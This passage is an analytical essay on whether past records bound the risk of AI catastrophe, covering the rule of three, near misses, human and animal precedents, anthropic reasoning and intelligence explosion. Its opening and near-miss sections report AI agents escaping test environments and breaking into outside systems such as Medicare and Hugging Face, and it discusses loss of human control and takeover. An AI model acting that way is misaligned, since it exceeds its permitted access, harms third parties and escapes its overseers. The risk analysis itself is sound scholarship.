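Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from official emails and text messages. The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI searched billions of past runs and had found the break-in by 12 August. It emailed the agency that operates Medicare on 10 September. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

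OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The article adds that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. The company was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing its records for more. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

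Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on the rule of three. Before 23 July, the company knew of no break-ins in the 141,006 runs that it later reviewed. Applying the rule then would have put the chance of a break-in below about one in 47,000 per run. The review found six, or one in 23,500, which is twice that limit. The calculation was correct, but nobody had checked the runs carefully enough to know whether there had been any break-ins. The six were also not independent, since four came from the same test and all six stemmed from the same mistake about internet access.

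A permanent loss of human control might start with an event as easy to miss as the Medicare break-in, such as an AI system gaining access that nobody knows about. A gradual loss of control would be harder to notice than mass death, just as a strangelet that consumed a star slowly would be harder to see than one that blew it up, so the clean record is weaker evidence against gradual loss of control than against mass death. This does not mean that a catastrophe has already happened unnoticed.

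### What near misses add

A near miss is an event that could have led to a disaster but didn't. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so engineers can learn from them without waiting for the disaster itself. The basic calculation is

expected catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Suppose that AI agents break into outside systems 100 times a year, each time with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.01 a year. If the number of break-ins doubles and the chance per break-in stays the same, the estimate doubles too. This estimate is more informative than a long record of zero catastrophes, because the number of break-ins can be observed and can change from year to year.

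The one in 10,000 is invented, though, and we can't get a better figure from the near misses. If 100 break-ins have caused no catastrophe, the rule of three shows only that the chance per break-in is below about 3%. The expected number of catastrophes from another 100 break-ins could then be up to three, just as with the billion users. The count of break-ins is also too low if companies miss incidents, and it rises when they start looking, even if the models haven't changed.

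Near misses are better at refuting optimistic assumptions about the early stages of a disaster. Two that someone might have held before July are that models would never leave a test environment without being told to, and that their developer would notice at once if they did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents moving through its network, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. According to OpenAI's own account, an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May. Any risk estimate that assumed quick detection now needs revising upwards.

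OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and has tightened isolation, monitoring and training. If these measures work, next year's risk may be lower because of the near miss. An outsider can't easily tell whether a run of near misses means the danger is growing or developers are getting better at catching it early.

People can also take a near miss as proof that the safety margin was adequate. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals of the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way to the point of failure, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. The erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening, so it could not show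 how much margin was left. Likewise, an AI system's escape from a test cannot show how much margin was left, even if the system does little damage outside the test.

### Conversations, old models and small harms

The deployment record does put a very low limit on the risk from an ordinary conversation. If a billion people have ten conversations a week for a year without a catastrophe, the chance that a given conversation causes one is below about one in 170 billion, which a user can safely ignore. This limit assumes that the conversations are independent and that the next one is typical.

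The limit doesn't cover unusual users. For deliberate mass killing with AI's help, only a serious attempt by someone capable of carrying it out counts as a trial, and nobody knows how many such attempts there have been.

The record also supports continuing to use an old model in the same way. If a model has run unchanged for two years, with steady use and no catastrophe, the 95% ceiling on the risk of catastrophe is 0.4% for one more day, 12% for another month and 78% for another year. The record therefore gives little reassurance over longer periods, even when the model has become no more capable.

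Developers can measure the rate of harms that happen often enough to count. Anthropic's review found three separate incidents in 141,006 runs. The company could fix the cause and then carefully check another 141,006 similar runs. If the fix had made no difference, the company would expect three more incidents, and the chance of finding none would be only about 5%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the fix had worked.

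## Do human and animal intelligence show that powerful minds are safe?

People who think fears about AI are overblown often point out that billions of humans, each a general intelligence, are alive today and none has taken over. Most humans grow up to care about others, so a learning system can evidently come to do so. Animals of very different intelligence have also shared the planet for hundreds of millions of years.

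Human and animal minds are existence proofs, which show that something is possible but not how often it happens or how far it can go. Birds showed that flight was possible, but not how heavy a flying object could be. A large airliner weighs several hundred tonnes, far more than a swan. Human intelligence is also a poor estimate of the maximum, because a brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull small enough to be born, while a data centre has neither limit.

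### Billions of people and no world ruler

More than 100 billion people have lived, by the usual estimates. Many were brilliant, some were ruthless, and a few led armies that conquered large territories. None of them wiped out humanity or gained permanent control of it. If we treat each life as an independent trial, the rule of three puts the chance that a given person does either below about 3 in 100 billion, with 95% confidence.

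However, the eight billion people alive now are a sizeable fraction of everyone who has ever lived, so the exact ceiling on the chance that one of them destroys humanity is about 21%. Most earlier lives shouldn't count as trials anyway, because someone like a farmer in 3000 BC could not have destroyed humanity even if he had wanted to. Perhaps fifty people have ever been able to order a large nuclear attack. If those are the only trials, the ceiling for the next such person is about 6%.

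The definition of AI catastrophe used here includes mass death, which human leaders have caused repeatedly. The Second World War alone killed more than 50 million people. Human history can therefore bound only the risk of extinction and permanent domination.

Limits that all humans share are the main reason the worst people have not done more harm. A dictator has one body, sleeps every night and dies within about a century. He is not vastly cleverer than his subjects, and he needs soldiers, officials and farmers who can disobey him or conspire against him. Software lacks most of these limits. Its owner can copy it like any other file, run it faster on better hardware, and alter it. A general has to recruit his followers one by one, whereas some 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days. If these limits explain the human record, that record is evidence only about beings that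 have them, and AI does not meet the condition that the trials share the same mechanism.

A better version of the argument is that people of roughly equal power restrain one another, so many AI systems might also restrain one another and keep the world stable. That might work if the systems failed independently, but copies of the same model probably wouldn't. Human history also provides little evidence about societies in which some members think much faster than others.

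### How people come to care about others

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made a more careful argument from human minds in 2022. Genes can't contain instructions to love a particular dog. They build a brain with some simple rewards and a powerful ability to learn, and a person's values develop from experience. Yet people reliably end up caring about their friends, their children and often their dogs. Some care enough about animals far weaker than themselves to give up meat. Something must explain how people come to have these values, and Turner and Pope think researchers should look for that explanation before designing an AI's values from abstract theory. They expect the first general AI systems to form values in a way that is closer to human learning than to the idealised agents of that theory.

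This is good evidence against the extreme view that a learning process can't produce a mind that cares about anything beyond its own rewards. It doesn't put an upper bound on the risk, and Turner and Pope don't claim that it does. They reject the argument that because alignment works for people and dogs, it will probably work for slightly superhuman machines. They want to understand the mechanism well enough to build it on purpose.

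The usual reply is that the mechanism that makes people kind may depend on circumstances an AI wouldn't share. For many years, children need people who can help them, punish them or leave them. Someone raised with the power to win every dispute might not turn out kind. Humans treat the weak much worse than they treat their equals, as factory farming shows.

Defenders of the argument can answer that an AI developer only has to learn how the kindest humans became kind and reproduce that process, as aircraft designers copied the principle of the wing from birds without copying feathers. That seems fair, but it requires a theory of how values form, and nobody has one good enough to identify which features of a human upbringing matter. The human process also fails sometimes: psychologists commonly estimate that around 1% of adults are psychopaths, which a society can tolerate when people have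 roughly equal power. If a developer's process failed as often, and a failed model were run as a billion copies, the 99% of attempts that succeeded would offer no protection.

Pope and Nora Belrose later went further in the essay "AI is easy to control", arguing that developers have far better tools for controlling AI than anyone has for controlling people. Developers can read and change every number inside a model and test it in as many situations as they like, while parents can't directly adjust a child's values. By their reasoning, if most people turn out decent despite such crude methods of upbringing, getting good behavior from AI should be easier. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by someone much more pessimistic, reports that Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

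That 1% is an estimate rather than an upper bound, and it depends on how much control the tools give. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having a model's numbers is very far from understanding what they do, and that research into what they do has been slow. Events in 2026 support this objection, since OpenAI had complete access to the models that broke into Hugging Face and was still surprised by the attack.

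In the discussion of the first reply, one participant is very optimistic about language models that are not much smarter than the smartest humans, and worries mainly about systems that are. Human upbringing is at least relevant evidence about the less capable systems, but it fails the condition of equal or greater strength for the more capable ones, because no parent has ever raised a child much more capable than all of humanity.

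### Clever animals, and one exception

Intelligence varies enormously among animals, and the most intelligent species haven't generally driven out the rest. Crows live alongside pigeons, and octopuses alongside clams. Toothed whales have had large brains for millions of years without taking over the oceans. Insects have tiny brains, yet they outnumber the animals with larger ones. In nature, intelligence looks like one useful trait among many, no more likely than good eyesight to let a species dominate the world.

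As a set of trials, this has real merits. The species are numerous, many of them evolved intelligence separately, and fossils would reveal a worldwide disaster. The trouble is that one species did take over. Suppose that an observer 300,000 years ago had applied the rule of three to the previous 500 million years, in which animals had brains but no animal species had wiped out large numbers of others across the world. The ceiling on the chance of its happening in the next 300,000 years would have been

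3 × 300,000 / 500,000,000 = 0.18%

It then happened, which doesn't prove that the calculation was invalid, since unlikely things do happen. But the more likely explanation is that humans were a new kind of trial. They had language and hands, and could pass on what they learned, so each generation started with more knowledge than the last. The history of other animals over five hundred million years was therefore no evidence about what such a species would do.

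The effect of human intelligence on large mammals is reasonably well documented. A 2024 review by Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, counts at least 161 species of large mammal that have disappeared in the last 50,000 years or so. The biggest species suffered most, with only 11 left of the 57 plant-eaters that weighed over a tonne. Some researchers blame the changing climate. Svenning and colleagues mainly blame humans, because earlier ice ages were about as harsh but did not have this effect on large animals, and because the losses on different continents tend to follow the arrival of people.

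Many bird species died out too, especially on islands. Rob Cooke and colleagues estimate in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (2023) that about 1,400 bird species, roughly one in nine, have died out over the past 130,000 years. More than half of these left no known remains, so their number comes from a statistical model and is less certain than the number of extinct mammals.

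Extinction rates have risen far above their natural level, commonly by an estimated 100 to 1,000 times. That estimate assumes that one species in a million would normally die out each year. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) gives evidence that the natural rate is substantially lower, which would mean humans have multiplied it by more than previously thought.

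Hardly any of these extinctions were deliberate. Settlers hunted for food, cleared forests for farms, and brought rats and cats. Humans drove the dodo extinct while pursuing their own plans for Mauritius, without any hostility towards it.

### The gorilla's position

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the corresponding worry about AI the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans became more intelligent than gorillas, whose future now depends on what humans allow. Russell asks whether people can keep control of their own affairs in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

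Mountain gorillas illustrate his point. Their numbers have recovered to just over a thousand because people decided to protect them with guards, vets and tourist money. They have fared better than the dodo, and their recovery shows that a more powerful species can choose to be kind, but the gorillas had no say in that choice.

The comparison has two weak points. Gorillas and people compete for the same land, because both are large animals that need to eat. An AI system has no use for fruit or farmland as food, so one cause of the extinctions would be missing. (It would still need electricity, metals and somewhere to put the computers, and an AI that wanted a great deal of computing might want a great deal of land as well.)

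More importantly, gorillas didn't design humans, whereas AI developers choose their systems' aims, test early versions and keep the power to switch them off, with mixed success. The comparison will therefore alarm mainly people who already believe that developers can't reliably choose an AI's aims, and it doesn't support that belief.

Humans went from a few scattered bands to space travel in a very short time by geological standards. Some researchers expect AI to make a similar leap, which they call the sharp left turn, in which its abilities suddenly spread across many fields while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope disputes the parallel in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Other animals pass on only their genes, he argues, and what they learn during their lives is lost when they die. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, they suddenly gained a source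 of progress that evolution had not been using. Pope argues that AI developers have no such unused source because they already train their models on humanity's accumulated writing. The essay won a $50,000 first prize in a 2023 contest on AI, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

Pope's explanation makes a repeat of that leap less likely, but it doesn't rule out other leaps. AI systems that help to build their successors might be another new way for progress to accumulate. METR has tentatively found that AI already accounts for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

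The rise of humans shows that a more intelligent species can badly harm others without meaning to. Like the reassuring cases, though, it is only an existence proof, and one case can't show how often the same thing would happen with AI.

### What 200,000 years of survival can bound

Human survival does put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, though not from AI. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) derive this bound from how long humanity has survived. Survival time covers all natural hazards at once, including any that nobody has thought of, which a total of the known hazards would leave out.

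The method is the rule of three with years as trials. If humanity has a constant chance μ of natural extinction each year, then the chance of lasting t years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use two standards instead of the usual 95%. Humanity would have had a one in ten chance of lasting this long at the rates in the table's third column, and a one in a million chance at those in the fourth.

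| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk is probably below | Annual risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

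(The 95% standard used elsewhere falls between the two. For the Ethiopian fossils it gives 3/200,000, or one in 67,000.)

Other evidence supports the limit. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, well below the first row. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. By a recent estimate, supervolcanic eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, more often than the limit of once in 67,000 years, but evidently they don't each kill everyone. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, may have sharply reduced the human population, but that is controversial, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

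This is a fairly good upper bound by the five conditions. People have faced the same hazards as today's, at about the same strength, for a great many years, and extinction would have been obvious to any later observer. The bound requires only the modest assumption that natural risks have not grown. Modern technology and a larger population probably make most of them smaller.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude human-made risks because their limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, but nuclear weapons did not exist for nearly all of that time. The limit also cannot bound the risk from engineered diseases or artificial general intelligence, which they mention as possible future risks.

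They suspect that human-made risks are much larger. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, his lower estimate would put the extinction risk that year at about one in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious limit in the table and over 250 times the strictest. Both inputs are guesses, so this calculation is only an illustration.

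Of the 200,000 years that humans have existed, only the four or so in which chatbots have been in wide use could count as evidence about the risk from AI.

### Must survivors discount their own record?

All these figures treat human survival as ordinary evidence. Many writers on catastrophic risk think that is a mistake, because people could not have observed anything else. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is named for the past events that people could never discover in their own history, because those events would have prevented them from existing. The paper claims that this shadow makes people underestimate the worst dangers.

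Their example is an eruption like Toba. Suppose that in each million years there is a probability P of one, and that humans survive it with probability Q. Among the histories in which humans survive, the fraction with an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, the fraction is 1/11, so survivors looking back would underestimate the frequency of eruptions by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical records for events that would certainly kill everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already used the ratio of true to apparent frequency as a measure of overconfidence.

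They apply this to the Earth's craters. Geologists have found no trace of a 100-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in the past half billion years, but they would have found none no matter how common such asteroids were. They accept that the problem is smaller when the evidence comes from other sources, such as astronomers' direct counts of asteroids.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this worry. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past, and recalculated the limits for survivors who had passed it. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits weaken by less than a factor of two, however slow the step. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few lucky species that reached science would have done so unusually fast, so their history would be short, while human history is long.

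The correction is large only if science takes a nearly fixed period of almost 200,000 years to develop, so that no species could develop it much sooner. In that case, all scientists would find that their species had survived for a long time, however high the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed period is implausible, because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread.

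*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that no correction is needed. To see why, suppose the record in the eruption example covers eleven million years and contains one eruption, which humans survived. We can then compare the hypothesis that P, the chance of an eruption per million years, is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11.

Suppose first that we already know humans survived. Survivors would see exactly one eruption 39% of the time in the more dangerous world, but only 10% of the time in the safer one. Seeing one eruption therefore favours the more dangerous world by about 4 to 1. This is a real effect, and it underlies the anthropic shadow.

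But survival is also evidence. Humans would have a 0.14% chance of lasting eleven million years in the dangerous world and a 39% chance in the safer one, which favours the safer world by about 280 to 1. Together, the two effects favour it by about 70 to 1. The frequency in the record is exactly 1/11. Thomas says that Ćirković and colleagues count the first effect but overlook the second, much as a doctor might read a test result correctly but forget how rare the disease is.

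Thomas makes a similar complaint about the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The models take it as given that humans survived long enough to become scientists, which leaves out the survival itself as evidence. When Thomas includes it, he gets the original limits back unchanged, even if science needs a fixed 200,000 years to develop.

Thomas argues that survivors can treat their survival as evidence, even if their position seems peculiar. The argument uses an imaginary Martian, Jill, whose existence never depended on the Earth's volcanoes. She could have discovered that they had killed everyone on Earth, and nobody would tell her to discount her finding that they haven't. Jack, on Earth, knows all the same facts about the volcanoes. The only difference is that he also knows he is Jack, and it is hard to see how he could learn anything about geology from that.

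Thomas admits that his argument depends on a disputed principle, that people should match their beliefs to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers will ever exist. Some philosophers instead start with an observer who doesn't yet know who or when they are. Learning this can then shift the odds between worlds with many observers and worlds with few. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier critique offered with extreme uncertainty, also traces the supposed effect to the choice of which observers to count oneself among. Our own existence is therefore hard to weigh as evidence, but Thomas seems to have the better case, since the alternative would make the odds of an ordinary coin toss depend on how many people its result brought into existence.

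Ćirković and colleagues say that Hut and Rees's cosmic-ray argument about vacuum decay should give no comfort, because nobody could have observed the disaster. Thomas would count its absence so far as ordinary evidence. If he is right, Tegmark and Bostrom's correction is unnecessary, and the stricter limit it replaced can be restored.

The question also arises for AI, since nobody would be here to report on a system that had killed everyone. On Thomas's view, that is no reason to discount the clean record since 2022, though the record is still only four years long.

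## Has history or the universe already run a closer test of advanced AI?

A single human mind is a weak substitute for advanced AI, partly because one person can do little alone. Human civilisation is far more capable than any of its members, and it has improved its own tools for thousands of years without destroying itself. Civilisations on other planets, if there are any, may have built advanced AI long before us, perhaps with results that astronomers could see.

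### Civilisation as a self-improving system

Some researchers fear an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one until machines are far beyond human control. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that self-improving systems are all around us and don't explode. Factory robots help make better factory robots. An empire's armies conquer land that pays for larger armies, and investors reinvest their profits. Science may be the closest comparison with self-improving AI, because each discovery supplies ideas and instruments for the next. Chollet had already claimed in *The Singularity is not coming* that science advances at a steady rate even though the number of scientists grows exponentially.

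Chollet attributes this to bottlenecks. In an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. As knowledge accumulates, scientists need longer training, specialise more narrowly and find it harder to work together. He expects AI to be one more tool in this process, like earlier inventions that helped people think.

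Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He points out that the world economy has grown exponentially, and argues that without people finding ways around bottlenecks, it would have run out of wheat in 1200.

That refutes the claim that self-improving systems can only progress in a straight line. But exponential growth can be slow enough to give people time to adapt. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. The world economy therefore still lends some support to Chollet's view that feedback needn't cause an explosion.

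Yudkowsky's better objection is that human brains stayed much the same throughout. Every scientist is born knowing nothing and can pass on ideas only by talking and writing, whereas an AI's knowledge can be copied in full. He agrees that recent science has advanced roughly linearly, but blames human bureaucracy. If AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, he suggests, a shortage of computers for experiments might cut the gain to fiftyfold, which would still make progress very fast. The figure of fifty is a guess, but it is hard to believe there would be no gain at all.

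He also cites the board game Go. People had studied it for many centuries when the program AlphaGo Zero overtook them all in three days by playing against itself. Slow human progress on a problem evidently doesn't limit how fast a machine can progress. Go is an unusually easy case, though, because the rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for an experiment.

### Companies and states

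Civilisation as a whole has no plans, but a company or a state sometimes acts as if it has them. Large manufacturers routinely design modern airliners, which nobody could do alone. Some people conclude that we already live with superhuman agents and keep them in check with laws, elections and competition. There are about 200 states and many millions of companies. States have killed tens of millions of people, but no state or company has wiped out humanity or taken permanent control of it.

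The obvious objection is that institutions are made of people, so an institution that turns against humanity, like a dictator, depends on people who can refuse to take part. The East India Company conquered much of India in pursuit of profit, with an army at times larger than Britain's. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the British government took over its territories the following year. A company staffed by copies of one AI model might not depend on people who can refuse.

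Institutions also make decisions at human speed. A board of directors may take a month to decide something, and the people affected can read about the decision, object, or go to court. People could not restrain a company in the same way if it made a year's worth of decisions overnight.

Large groups aren't always cleverer than their best members, either. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, and chess doesn't divide into separate jobs as neatly as building an airliner does. But the result supports the view that institutions are superhuman mainly in how much they can do at once. The record of companies and states is therefore better evidence about a large team of human-level AI systems than about a system that thinks faster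 or better than any person. Even for the team, the record is relevant only if the members can disobey.

### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that research would get harder for machines as it has for people, because the problems themselves get harder. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chip makers doubled the power of their hardware about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took far more effort because their research became eighteen times less productive.

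He gives four other reasons to doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence. The slowest part of a process limits its overall speed, so if nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the whole would be only ten times faster. Hardware also has physical limits, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Exponential increases in computing power have produced at best steady gains in chess, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes. Finally, he thinks supporters of this extraordinary claim have not provided the extraordinary evidence it needs.

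The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent machines. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person enabled him to invent a computer when the average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He also cites a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

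These are good reasons to doubt that an explosion would continue for long. They are less reassuring about catastrophe, because Thorstad is arguing against a machine many times more intelligent than any human, and a much weaker one might help someone kill millions of people. Growth can also be large before it levels off. The world's population never became infinite, but it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A burst of AI progress that stopped after a year could still cross a capability threshold.

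People also did the research in Thorstad's fields, as they did in Chollet's. Chip makers overcame falling research productivity for decades by hiring more researchers and spending more money. AI could add research effort much faster than universities can train scientists, and the result would then depend on whether that effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

### What AI adds to AI research

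Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the return on this kind of reinvested thinking as the key issue. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published a rough estimate of it. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computing power. The condition is

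(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

Efficiency here means how little computation a company needs to train a model of a given ability. The first term compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this term is about 1. The third term is about 6.5, because a 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The second term must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

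Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI made programmers more productive at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff thought that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that comes to

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

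Feedback at 9% still speeds up research, but the acceleration fades unless companies keep adding people or computing power. The true figure for the period was probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high and research depends on more than human labour. But 9% is an average, and the latest models have probably added more per point than the earlier ones. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which is consistent with a rising return. Past feedback below the threshold therefore doesn't limit how strong the feedback from the next model could be.

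The estimate could also mislead in the other direction. Some improvements soon run out. Software already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can only become twice as efficient. Better algorithms may also need ever larger training runs to be useful, in which case progress would stall without more chips. And AI might get much better at tasks that computers can check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at everything else.

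The fourfold gain is the median answer from 130 research staff whom Anthropic polled in March 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true gain was probably somewhat smaller. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that line counts almost certainly exaggerate the gain.

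A test that Anthropic repeats with each new model is more informative. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But people choose the goal and the measure of success, and choosing goals is the part of research where Anthropic still finds Claude much weaker than its staff.

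Another test measured judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what they would do next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The trend is informative, but the comparison is unfair to the researchers because Anthropic deliberately chose their mistakes and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions.

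By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard way to calculate such figures and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI's work.

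The share of the work Claude does also doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up a project. If 26% of the work took 26% of a project's time, and Claude did it instantly while the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. The rest is speeding up too, but unevenly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code faster than people can check it, so checking has become the bottleneck, much as Chollet would have predicted. Anthropic is trying to get round this with an automated reviewer, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. The company calculates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so people still have much to check for now.

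### Machines from other stars

Suppose another civilisation built an AI that destroyed it and then spread from star to star in search of energy and materials. At 5% of the speed of light, a machine could cross our galaxy in about two million years. The galaxy is over ten billion years old, so machines from an early civilisation would have had plenty of time to reach us. Astronomers have found no sign of such machines.

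Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's late formation to bound the rate of external disasters at less than one every billion years, and they included a hostile, space-colonising race of robots among those disasters. That puts the chance that such robots destroy the Earth in the next century below one in ten million. The bound applies only to an alien AI that travels here, so it doesn't cover an AI built on Earth or an alien AI that killed its makers and stayed at home.

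Tegmark and Bostrom extended the limit to colliders, but extending it to AI built on Earth would require knowing how often other civilisations build AI. Their method also suits robots less well than vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed a roughly constant rate of disasters, but nobody could build robots until stars had made the heavier elements and intelligent life had evolved. If robot races became common only recently, the Earth's formation date is weaker evidence against them.

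### Perhaps no trials at all

To put an upper limit on AI risk by observing the sky, we would need to count the civilisations that built advanced AI. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the number of stars by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets on which life begins. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this method can go badly wrong when people use a single best guess for each fraction.

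In their simplest example, a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and a civilisation appears around a star only if nine conditions are all met. If each has a one in ten chance, the galaxy should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is a negligible e⁻¹⁰⁰. But suppose nobody knows the nine chances, and each could equally well be anything from zero to 20%. The average chance is still one in ten, and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. Yet the chance of an empty galaxy is now about 21%, because a few very low values are enough to make even one civilisation unlikely.

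The real uncertainties are much larger, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used the range of views in the scientific literature, and the lack of any sign of other civilizations, to estimate a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If we are alone, there have been no past trials, so the rule of three sets no limit on the risk.

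### Too fast to see

A silent sky might also be misleading. If a civilisation's machines spread at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their expansion does. They may also prevent anyone from evolving in the regions they take over, in which case observers would exist only where the machines had not yet arrived. This is the same selection effect as with vacuum decay.

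The size of the effect depends on the speed. Suppose that expansions begin at a steady rate everywhere in a universe that isn't itself expanding. Of all those whose light has had time to reach us, the share that we could see before they arrived is

1 − (v/c)³

where v is the speed of expansion and c is the speed of light. The share is 87.5% at half the speed of light, 27% at nine-tenths and only 3% at 99%. Slow expansion would therefore be easy to notice, while very fast expansion would usually be either out of sight or already here.

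Robin Hanson and colleagues built a fuller model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They argue that humans appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history, and that expanding civilisations explain this because they leave little room for latecomers. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one 200 million to two billion years from now. The sky could look empty from here even if there were a great many of them.

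Their model also covers quiet civilisations, which don't expand. If expanding civilisations develop from quiet ones, our galaxy could have had even one other quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations go on to expand. That would imply an enormous number of civilisations that stopped before expanding, but the model doesn't distinguish those that AI destroyed from those that died some other way or were content to stay where they were. The argument also depends on humans being early, which is uncertain because nobody knows how many unlikely steps our evolution required.

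### Three explanations for silence

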